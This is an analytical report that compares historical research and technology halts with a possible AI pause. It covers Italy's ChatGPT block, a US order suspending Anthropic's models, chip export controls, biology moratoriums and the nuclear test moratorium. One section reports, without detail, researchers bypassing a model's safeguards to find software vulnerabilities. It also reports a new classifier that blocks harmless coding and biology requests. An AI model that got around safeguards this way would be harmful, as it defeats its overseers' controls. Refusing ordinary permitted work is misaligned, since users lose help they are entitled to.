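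The first study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), appeared while the block was still in force. It used the public records of more than 8,000 people on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to compare how programmers' activity changed in Italy with how it changed in Austria and France. On the first two working days of the block, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation became about half as likely to publish a release (a packaged version of their software). Over the next three working days, the difference was no longer significant.

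The halving was from a low starting rate, since only about 2.4% of these programmers published a release on a typical day. Their total activity did not change significantly, and the block had no clear effect on programmers who listed no organisation. Italians also searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and used Tor, a network that hides a user's location, more often. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had probably lost time setting up these workarounds.

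*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the pair's earlier paper and reached a different result. It followed more than 36,000 GitHub users for four working days before Italy's ChatGPT block and four after it began, and added Spain to the comparison. It found no significant overall change in broader measures of output, although Italians resolved fewer GitHub issues (bug reports and requests). Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the block, perhaps because they no longer lost time to ChatGPT's mistakes, but this effect then shrank.

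Unlike the other two papers, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers the period after access returned. It uses data on 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. It measures output by counting new projects, changes to code and proposed changes, and matches the Italians with similar programmers abroad.

| Programmers, by time on GitHub | Output during the block | Output in the four weeks after |
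|---|---|---|
| All | 6.4% lower | 0.7% lower |
| Newest quarter | 15.2% lower | 8.5% lower |
| Middle half | 5.0% lower | 0.9% lower |
| Longest-standing quarter | 0.4% higher | 7.1% higher |

The only results clearly different from zero are the falls during the block for all programmers and for the newest quarter of them. The newest programmers' shortfall after the block is borderline, so it is weak evidence of lasting disruption.

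The figures for all programmers suggest that output returned to normal but did not rise enough to make up for the earlier fall. A 6.4% fall over four weeks equals about 1.8 days of normal output. To make that up in the next four weeks, Italian programmers would have had to produce 6.4% more than usual. Their estimated output in that period was slightly below usual, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, which rules out a full catch-up in that time. They could have made up the work later.

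In contrast to the other results, Italians reviewed and discussed other people's code 9.6% more after the block than before it. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT freed time for this, but Italians also had ChatGPT before the block, so its return does not easily explain the increase.

The studies disagree about beginners. The length of the observation period can't fully explain this, because Bonabi and colleagues also find that overall output fell in the first week. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a programmer produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much. The two studies also defined beginners differently. Because the effects are so small, these choices may be enough to reverse their direction.

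Workarounds complicate all the estimates. Some people still used ChatGPT through a VPN, which would make the loss of access look less harmful than it was. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built with OpenAI's technology, also kept working. But Bonabi and colleagues found similar effects in programming languages that Copilot supported and in those it did not, so few programmers seem to have switched to it.

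ChatGPT was only four months old when the block began. METR has since measured a speed-up from AI tools at Anthropic, so losing access to them would probably slow researchers far more now.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

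The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws. It later confirmed this by testing several weaker models.

On 26 June the government let Mythos return to a limited set of users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day.

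By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The halt therefore led to a fix for a specific weakness, but there is little evidence that it made the model much safer overall.

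The promises Anthropic made alongside the fix may last longer than the classifier. It offered the government expanded access to important models before release, along with staff and compute for joint research. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to find and use. Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so the order probably sped up and widened existing cooperation.

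There is little evidence that anyone else changed course. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after Fable returned, some customers complained of blocked biology questions and tighter limits on coding, but these complaints were about the new safeguards and don't show that people left because of the shutdown. Customers had also had access to Fable for only three days before the shutdown, so few could have built their work around it.

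OpenAI, a rival, had to give the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. The June order may have encouraged this, but the government had already been working on its approach to frontier AI security for weeks, so it might have asked for a preview anyway.

Other effects remain predictions. Kahn reported that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected investors to lose confidence and many Chinese-born researchers to leave American labs for China. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* argues that other countries now have a strong reason to build frontier models of their own. Neither article names a researcher, investor or government that had changed plans.

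Because the order covered foreign employees, it could have slowed research by working like a short ban on using the newest model to develop the next one. Anthropic did not say in either statement how many researchers this affected. Even if falling back on an older model had slowed all its research by 10%, 19 days without the newest model would have delayed that research by about two days.

### The H20 halt and the return to China

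Nvidia designed the H20 as a weaker AI chip that it could sell to China despite US export controls, according to The Sun. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for those sales, which effectively stopped them. The research firm Rhodium Group says the government reversed course in mid-July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump on 10 July, and four days later the company announced that the government had assured it of licences.

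David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, gave competition as one reason for lifting the halt on H20 sales. According to The Star's *Nvidia says it will resume sales of 'H20' AI chips to China* (2025), Sacks called the chip outdated and said the United States should make things "a little bit difficult for Huawei", Nvidia's main Chinese rival. Lifting the halt was also part of trade negotiations in which China agreed to sell rare-earth minerals to the United States.

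Nvidia expected its customers to return. DeepLearning.AI's *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* reports that Nvidia ordered 300,000 more H20s in July and warned buyers that demand might exceed supply. But the Chinese government discouraged the purchases. About two weeks after the U.S. reversal, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that someone could track the chips or turn them off remotely, according to AP's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

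Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that by 12 August Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies advising against the H20. The advice was strongest for government and national security work. Officials also questioned Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent about wanting to use American chips. Few H20 buyers came back, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

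Allowing Nvidia to sell China a better chip revived sales only for a while. In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case, but by then the Chinese government was encouraging companies to buy domestic chips, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that a US official said in July that deliveries had begun in very small numbers. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and stopped again. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) noted that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the stop was permanent.

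### What happened to Chinese chip makers

Huawei and most other Chinese suppliers shipped more AI chips after the H20 halt. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives estimates by the market research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

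These figures imply that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million chips in the first half of 2025, even though the H20 halt began that April. Its shipments were much lower a year later. Some buyers may have stocked up early in 2025, which would exaggerate the fall, but lifting the halt did not restore the old market.

Huawei's gain was about half as large as Nvidia's loss, counted in chips rather than computing power. Chinese chips also replaced Nvidia's better for some uses than for others. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that domestic suppliers had taken more than half the market, while Nvidia kept its lead in training the most capable models. Demand in China still exceeded supply that summer, so Chinese manufacturers could probably have sold most of what they made even if Nvidia had fully returned.

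It is hard to say how much of this shift came from the three-month halt, because longer-lasting controls encouraged the same shift. The United States began cutting Huawei off from advanced chips and chipmaking machinery in 2019 and introduced wider controls on AI chips for China in 2022. Huang told AP that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls. In Asia News Network's *China can buy Nvidia H20 chips again*, the analyst Su Lian Jye said that Chinese telecoms companies, banks and cloud providers had been buying more domestic chips for years, while Baidu and Alibaba were designing their own.

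The H20 halt did give Chinese buyers a new reason to switch to domestic chips, because it showed that the United States could cut off even a chip designed to comply with its rules. Buyers still had that reason after the halt ended. On 25 July, 11 days after Nvidia announced the H20's return, the AI company StepFun formed an alliance with Huawei and other domestic chip makers. The timing fits a loss of trust in American supply, but StepFun might have done the same because of the older controls. The Chinese government's advice against the H20 is another possible cause of the chip's weak sales, and many buyers might have returned without it.

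### Why a halt to research would be different

In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir treats both the chip controls and the June order as evidence that the world can no longer stop AI. He argues that when the United States restricted chips, capability "migrated rather than disappeared", and that rival models could already reproduce the behaviour that led to the June order.

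This is a reasonable warning about one-sided restrictions. Italian programmers could reach ChatGPT through a VPN, Anthropic's customers could use Opus 4.8 or a rival's model, and Chinese companies could buy from Huawei. But a joint halt to frontier research would leave people with only the models that already existed, unless someone broke the agreement. The ease of replacing one product is therefore weak evidence about whether such a halt would delay better ones.

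The quick recoveries are also poor evidence that research would catch up after a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic restored finished models, so users immediately regained the same capabilities. A developer returning from a research pause would still have to run the experiments and training it had missed.

The H20 halt is closer to a research pause because it restricted compute. Chinese models trail American ones, but older export controls, chip smuggling and the Chinese government's advice to buyers also affected how much compute Chinese developers had. It is therefore impossible to tell from that gap whether three months without new H20s delayed them at all.

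## Moratoriums in biology

Biologists have paused some of their own riskiest experiments since the 1970s, and the US government has stopped funding others. The best-known halt, on work with recombinant DNA (made by splicing together genes from different organisms), began more than fifty years ago, so its consequences have had time to appear. Later halts concerned gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or bacterium new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily.

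| Start of the halt | What stopped | Who stopped it | Length | What followed | Ten years after the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | Two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment | Scientists, through an open letter | 7 months | Safety rules graded by risk | Regulators had relaxed many of the rules |
| January 2012 | Work on how bird flu could spread between mammals | The researchers themselves | About a year, instead of 60 days | New US reviews of risky research | A later US review system was in force |
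| October 2014 | New US funding for work that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | US government | 3 years 2 months | An extra review before funding | The government had announced broader rules |
| May 2025 | US funding for a wider range of such work | US president | Apparently still in force | A lasting funding ban on part of the work | Not yet known |

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

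In the early 1970s biochemists learned to insert a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they divide. The bacteria could then supply many copies of the gene, and perhaps also the protein it codes for.

The first pause involved only one laboratory. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, warned that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene, and Mertz gave up the experiment.

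The historian Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then joined Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). By October 1973 they had copied frog genes in bacteria. Morrow had chosen frog DNA partly because it was less likely to cause alarm. Berg learned of the work only after they had finished it. His laboratory, which had paused, had fallen behind and lost its claim to have been first.

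The frog experiment suggested that bacteria could copy almost any gene, including dangerous ones. In July 1974 Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until the risks could be discussed at an international meeting. One kind would give bacteria types of drug resistance they did not already have, and the other would link genes from animal viruses to plasmids. The letter advised caution, but not a halt, in joining other animal DNA to plasmids. Many scientists objected, but *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that the moratorium was "universally observed".

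The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments ended in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where about 150 scientists met with lawyers, officials and journalists. Berg and Singer, who helped organise the meeting, concede that the participants had little data to base a decision on. In Gan's model of AI development, a pause reduces risk because researchers use it to learn about safety, but the seven months before Asilomar mainly gave scientists time to organise a meeting and agree on rules.

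The participants decided that research should resume under strict precautions, although some experiments stayed off limits. In July 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, issued guidelines that required researchers to match their precautions to the estimated risk. Some experiments required a P4 laboratory, the most secure type.

NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978, partly because biologists had discovered since the restart that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, which made bacteria less likely to express a stray animal gene. American and European scientists had also worked together to push for looser rules (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). Over the next few years NIH exempted some types of experiment and left more decisions to local institutions, according to *Policy and Governance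 Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health.

### Whether the field lost time

The moratorium itself seems to have set the field back only slightly. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic methods of gene cloning in November 1974, about halfway through the halt. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, before NIH issued its guidelines.

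Useful products arrived later than scientists at Asilomar had predicted. Berg and Singer attribute the delay to unexpected technical difficulties. They organised the meeting and so had an interest in that explanation, but it is plausible. Products began to appear in quantity only in the mid-1980s, and a seven-month moratorium on two kinds of experiment could explain only a small part of that wait.

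The guidelines that followed had a clearer effect. After Asilomar, several teams raced to clone the gene for insulin. Cloning the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory, and Yi describes how three of the teams dealt with that obstacle:

- Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard, whose home city of Cambridge was embroiled in a dispute over the safety of such work, ended up cloning rat genes in a P4 laboratory in Britain.
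- In early 1977 a researcher in Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF cloned the rat gene using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team kept working with the clones after discovering the breach, and eventually destroyed them.
- Boyer avoided the restrictions by hiring specialists to build an artificial insulin gene, because the guidelines were meant for natural DNA whose risks were unknown.

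Genentech and its partners produced human insulin in bacteria in September 1978, shortly before NIH began relaxing its recombinant DNA rules. Arthur Riggs, one of the scientists involved, later recalled that the recombinant DNA controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Yi argues that without Asilomar someone else might have produced human insulin first.

The restrictions may not have delayed insulin, but they changed the method used to make it and perhaps which team made it. The effect lasted, since the patents on using artificial genes became fundamental to the biotechnology industry. But it resulted from rules that stayed strict for years after the moratorium, so it is better evidence about what replaces a halt than about the halt itself.

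Only scattered examples exist of people leaving the field or taking their work elsewhere. Mertz moved to England after her doctorate and worked on other methods for studying tumour viruses, partly because of her concerns about genetic engineering. Gilbert also took his work abroad, but to a laboratory with stricter containment rather than a country with looser rules.

### The oversight that remained

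The 1976 guidelines required institutions with NIH funding to set up biosafety committees to oversee recombinant DNA work. The committees lasted longer than most of the rules they were meant to enforce. Most of them now also oversee other dangerous research, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

By 1982 the original task of NIH's national advisory committee was winding down, and over the next two years the committee took on responsibility for reviewing experiments that transfer genes into people, as *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* describes. It reviewed its first gene therapy protocol in 1989. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards, cut procedures for low-risk research and strengthen the local committees, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026).

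Some form of oversight would probably have followed without the moratorium. In 1973, a year before the letter, scientists at another conference had already asked for an expert panel on the hazards of recombinant DNA. But the moratorium set a deadline for addressing the question, and because of it scientists met to write the rules before laboratories had invested much in the deferred experiments.

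### The bird flu pause of 2012

In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Critics worried that the virus might escape or that someone might copy it as a weapon. In January 2012 leading bird flu researchers agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days. They did not resume until January 2013, Yandell reported the following month in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

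The pause lasted about six times as long as planned, probably because governments needed more than 60 days to decide on new rules. On 29 March 2012, shortly after the pause was due to end, the US government issued a policy on research that could cause great harm if misused. It covered work that made certain pathogens or toxins more lethal or easier to spread. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2012), officials could require a plan to reduce the risk and, if that was not enough, classify the research or end its funding. The government published two more policy documents on 21 February 2013, a month after the researchers had resumed their work.

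The researchers had already made the virus, so the pause could delay only later work. Nobody seems to have measured how much the pause set that work back. The argument continued after research resumed, and 21 months later the government imposed its own halt.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new projects that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible. It also encouraged researchers already doing such work to pause, according to BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014). NIH lifted the funding ban in December 2017 and introduced an extra review of grants for such research, according to The Verge Today's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017).

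The scope of the pause depended on how NIH staff interpreted it. In 2016, a committee of NIH scientists considered a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and let it proceed. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained the committee's emails and argues in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* that the reviewers relied on assumptions and avoided deeper checks. If so, the pause had a gap, but that is not evidence that American researchers moved work to China to escape it.

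The review system that followed had little visible effect. The magazine Reason (2025) reported that the review panel only ever examined a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. The pause may have discouraged researchers from proposing risky work, or the agencies, which chose the experiments that qualified for review, may have rarely referred such work to the panel. The number of reviews alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. That would require comparing the proposals researchers considered before and after the pause, including those they never submitted.

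The government was still extending its oversight ten years after the funding pause began, when the White House announced broader rules for risky pathogen studies in May 2024. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the rules to the COVID-19 pandemic and to concern about US-funded studies in Wuhan. According to Reason, the Trump administration suspended the 2024 policy before it took effect.

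### The restriction ordered in May 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Two days later NIH stopped accepting applications for it, and in June it began terminating or suspending existing projects. In July the American Society for Microbiology (2025), writing on behalf of 40 organisations, said that NIH had suspended dozens of grants, including some for research long recognised as essential to public health.

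虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. The disease spreads slowly and is treatable, so critics thought the government's suspensions were too broad. The campaign group Treatment Action Group said the suspended tuberculosis awards had all complied with existing biosafety rules.

The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement policy on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. Federal agencies may no longer fund work on a biological agent if the work meets two conditions. First, the work must aim at, or run a substantial risk of, one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible or bringing back an extinct one. Second, it must be capable of serious harm to society. If an experiment might produce one of those outcomes but does not meet both conditions, an independent body must review it before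 an agency can fund it. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The government gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to issue guidance, so the deadlines were 18 October and 17 November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension will end once both are in place. As of early December 2026, 19 months after the order, NIH does not appear to have announced an end to the suspension.

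Even then, projects that meet the full definition will remain ineligible for federal money, and others will need a review that should normally take up to 90 days. A temporary stop will have become a permanent ban for some researchers and a recurring delay for others, whereas restrictions on recombinant DNA research eased over time.

It is too early to know how many people will leave the field. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, told reporters that it could be "too permissive" or "too restrictive", depending on how officials apply it. Agencies had not yet put the policy into practice when they commented. There is also no good count of researchers who changed subject or moved abroad for the 2014 pause. Other fields, such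 as stem cell research under US funding limits, have better data on how interruptions affect researchers.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

Recombinant DNA research in 1974 resembled frontier AI development today in that a small number of laboratories did the leading work. Eleven people signed the 1974 moratorium letter, including Cohen and Boyer, who were ahead in the field. By contrast, the heads of the leading AI developers did not sign the 2023 open letter.

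The biologists also depended on public money. An NIH-funded researcher who ignored the guidelines could lose a grant, but private companies did not have to follow them. Critics objected to that gap in 1976. It remains in 2026, and the US government says it needs further legal powers to stop dangerous gain-of-function research from all US sources. Frontier AI companies raise most of their money from investors and customers, so withholding research grants would hardly slow them. A halt would require a law, an agreement among the companies, or control over something they all need, such as chips.

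Commercial interests were small in 1974, but they grew quickly, and the rules became harder to uphold. Stanford was seeking its patent while two of the inventors publicly called for restraint. By 1977, teams were racing to produce insulin, and an observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". AI companies already compete for customers and investors, so their position is much closer to the insulin teams' than to that of the scientists who signed the letter.

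Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, argued that the Asilomar meeting succeeded because the scientists raised the alarm themselves and acted before opponents had settled into fixed positions. He thought a similar meeting would fail on issues "beset with economic self-interest" or deep conflicts over values, such as stem cells and genetically modified crops. At a minimum, AI development also involves economic self-interest.

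### A model, or an easy request

Berg and Singer regard Asilomar as a model for regulating under uncertainty. In their view, scientists gained public trust by speaking up early, governments avoided restrictive national laws, and regulators could relax strict rules as evidence came in. They contrast this with fields in which governments act only after a disaster, or keep strict rules long after learning that the risk is small.

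Critics reply that it succeeded because the organisers kept the question narrow. According to Yi, David Baltimore opened the meeting by excluding the genetic engineering of humans and military uses of the technology from discussion. The organisers considered inviting the biologist Ethan Signer, who wanted to discuss who would control and benefit from genetic engineering, but decided against it. Yi adds that the moratorium did not address the commercial motives that were already emerging. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's recollection that researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions". By that account, the scientists were partly protecting their own freedom to work.

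Berg and Singer respond that they narrowed the agenda on purpose, because they had little time and laboratories were already planning the experiments that might endanger public health, while most of the uses that worried the critics were still far off. This is a fair defence of the agenda, but it also supports the critics' main point. Scientists everywhere complied with a request to put off two kinds of experiment for a few months while other gene cloning continued, which is weak evidence that they would have complied with a halt to all gene cloning.

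Amodei's proposed waiting period for AI models is similarly narrow, since it restricts only one use of each new model. But it would probably burden developers more, because AI companies increasingly rely on their newest models to build the next ones, whereas the biologists put off experiments they could do without for a while. A full stop to frontier training would be a much greater burden than either.

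Asilomar is more useful as an example of how to end a halt. AI Impacts and Carlsmith both worry about an AI pause that ends all at once. The biologists replaced their moratorium with graded rules, which NIH loosened over several years. Teams still raced each other afterwards, but under restrictions, which at least one team broke.

Regulators could loosen the rules because evidence of safety accumulated quickly. By 1995 researchers had carried out millions of recombinant DNA experiments without a known incident. Ruling out an accident rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 experiments without an accident, because 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05. Work on enhanced pathogens involves far fewer experiments, and a single accident could start a pandemic, so a good record over a few years proves little. That may be one reason the argument over gain-of-function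 research has continued through four US administrations.

Frontier AI is closer to the pathogen case, since developers train only a few leading models a year and the feared accident might be irreversible. Before relaxing the limits that followed a pause, a regulator would need tests that measure a model's danger directly, because it could not wait for thousands of uneventful training runs. Researchers would have to develop those tests during the pause or under the rules that replaced it.

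## Arms limits, test bans and crop bans after they ended

Strict rules replaced the moratorium on recombinant DNA when it ended, so the field could not return immediately to its earlier path. Limits on other technologies have ended more completely. In late 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for technologies that quickly returned to their previous trend after such limits ended, and found no clear example.

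### A search through several hundred graphs

Heninger defined overhang as the gap between what a technology can do because of a pause and what it could do without the pause. An example had to involve a pause with an outside cause, such as a law or a war, followed by rapid growth that came from better inputs. Heninger searched two datasets, one with cost and production figures for 135 technologies and one with 21 case studies of technological records. Overhang would appear in the data as a steady rise, a flat stretch, and then a steep climb back to the original trend line.

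The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and apart from one new record in 1947 it barely moved until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Once drivers put them in cars, the record climbed very fast for two years. It still fell short of Heninger's extrapolation of the 1920–1940 trend, and then it stalled again.

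Optical cables and particle accelerators showed a similar pattern, but for technical reasons. Existing designs had reached their limits, and progress resumed when engineers found new designs. Heninger also considered Prohibition in the United States, which lasted from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods improved. He could not find usable cost data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

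Heninger concluded that AI progress would more likely than not resume at its old speed or slower, and suggested three reasons: governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and recruits go elsewhere, and suppliers of the main input lose a customer.

The search of several hundred graphs is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because Heninger did not count how many of them contained a pause with an outside cause. If only a handful did, one partial rebound would be a fairly high rate. Yearly data would also hide most six-month pauses, whether or not the technology caught up. The search mainly shows that clean cases are rare.

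### Warships between the wars

A reader replied that the 1922 naval treaty might be a counterexample. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers, and the main limits lapsed at the end of 1936. By the reader's figures, the US Navy then grew from about 2 million tons in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945. Aircraft had improved greatly while the limits were in force, so each new carrier was also far more powerful than earlier ones.

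Heninger looked up naval tonnage from 1865 to 2011. The data seemed to show a rebound for the United States and perhaps for Italy, but not for the other great powers. A naval history blogger then persuaded Heninger not to trust the data, because they mixed warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten at some points. Heninger could not find an alternative that was accurate even to within a factor of two.

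Better figures would probably not make the example convincing, because the war is a simpler explanation for the American expansion. The United States had not built all the ships the treaties allowed, and Congress did not authorise it to do so until 1934. The largest expansion came in July 1940, after Germany had defeated France and more than three years after the limits lapsed. The blogger argued that without the war the navy would not have had more than 30 large carriers by 1945.

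The treaties had a clearer effect on which ships the navies built. They allowed the United States and Japan to finish some large warships as aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them, which gave both navies early experience with the type of ship that later dominated the Pacific war.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The best-documented surge after a halt came in nuclear testing. In August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend tests for a year from 31 October while it negotiated a ban with the Soviet Union and Britain. The Soviet Union made no such promise and tested until 3 November, but then stopped too. The halt lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspections.

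The following counts, compiled by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, appear in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 2 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 1 |
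| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 2 | 3 |

The United States and the Soviet Union both more than doubled their testing in 1958, the year the halt began, so estimates of how many tests they missed depend on the baseline. The Soviet Union would have carried out 64 tests from 1959 to 1962 at its 1957 rate, or 100 at its average rate for 1957 and 1958. It carried out 138, so by the end of 1962 it had more than made up the missed tests on either measure. The United States carried out 106 tests and had not made up the missed ones on either measure, since it would have carried out 128 at its 1957 rate or 218 at its two-year average.

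These figures count experiments, though, so they are weak evidence of how good the weapons were. Similarly, a developer that doubled its training runs after a pause would not necessarily have models twice as good.

### What the weapons laboratories did in the meantime

Both countries kept adding weapons to their stockpiles, but Wellerstein (2021) writes in *An unearthly spectacle* that the lack of testing stifled innovation in warheads. American designers worked from the data of their 1958 tests. Glenn Seaborg, chair of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to President Kennedy in November 1961 that the designers had taken those data about as far as they could, and that the newest weapons departed as far from tested designs as was prudent. His letter is published with the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961). Designers could therefore use theory in place of experiments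 for a while, but with diminishing returns.

Some of the designs had faults that only a test could reveal. Robert Thorn, deputy director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told Congress in 1985 that the laboratories had certified some weapons without testing them during the moratorium, and that some of these later failed. The laboratories opposed a test ban, so Thorn had a reason to stress the failures. But AI developers could make the same mistake if they spent a pause refining methods they could try only in small experiments.

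The American ability to test also decayed. Ogle (1985), who helped run the American tests, describes this decline in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*. In mid-1959 the head of Los Alamos put the chance of ever resuming tests at about 50% and planned to move about a tenth of the testing staff to other work. By the end of that year, the government had let its main Pacific test site run down so far that preparing it for tests would take 12 months.

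Other staff found related work. Those at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, planned to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering, including a harbour in Alaska. The halt also shifted research towards detecting and hiding tests. Livermore and Sandia, a third laboratory, put much of their testing effort into preparing underground explosions that would help scientists learn to detect secret tests. Researchers also set off conventional explosives in large salt cavities and confirmed that a cavity muffles the shock, which would make a test easier to hide.

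When the halt ended, the United States was able to resume underground testing about two weeks after the first Soviet explosion, largely because the civil engineering and detection projects had kept specialists and equipment in use. The four colleagues who finished Ogle's book regard that as luck rather than planning. No comparable projects had preserved the capacity for atmospheric tests, which did not resume until April 1962, although political reluctance caused some of the delay.

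An AI company in a training halt would be closer to the underground case. It would still need its data centres and many of its engineers to serve customers, so it could probably restart quickly.

### Catch-up, secret preparation or crisis

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and began two days later. According to Ogle's history, it conducted 45 tests in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton. President Kennedy complained that the Soviets had "prepared to test while we were at the table negotiating".

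The Soviet Union had prepared for the tests during the moratorium, but probably not for the whole three years. Herbert Scoville, who briefed American officials on the tests in November 1961, said that design work had continued vigorously since 1958. He thought the logistics had begun only in the spring of 1961 and the heavy build-up in the north had not started until July. The moratorium did not forbid design work or logistical preparations. Seaborg worried that even the treaty then under negotiation would allow the Soviet Union to prepare for another series in the same way, and the officials at the meeting could not think of a clause that would prevent it.

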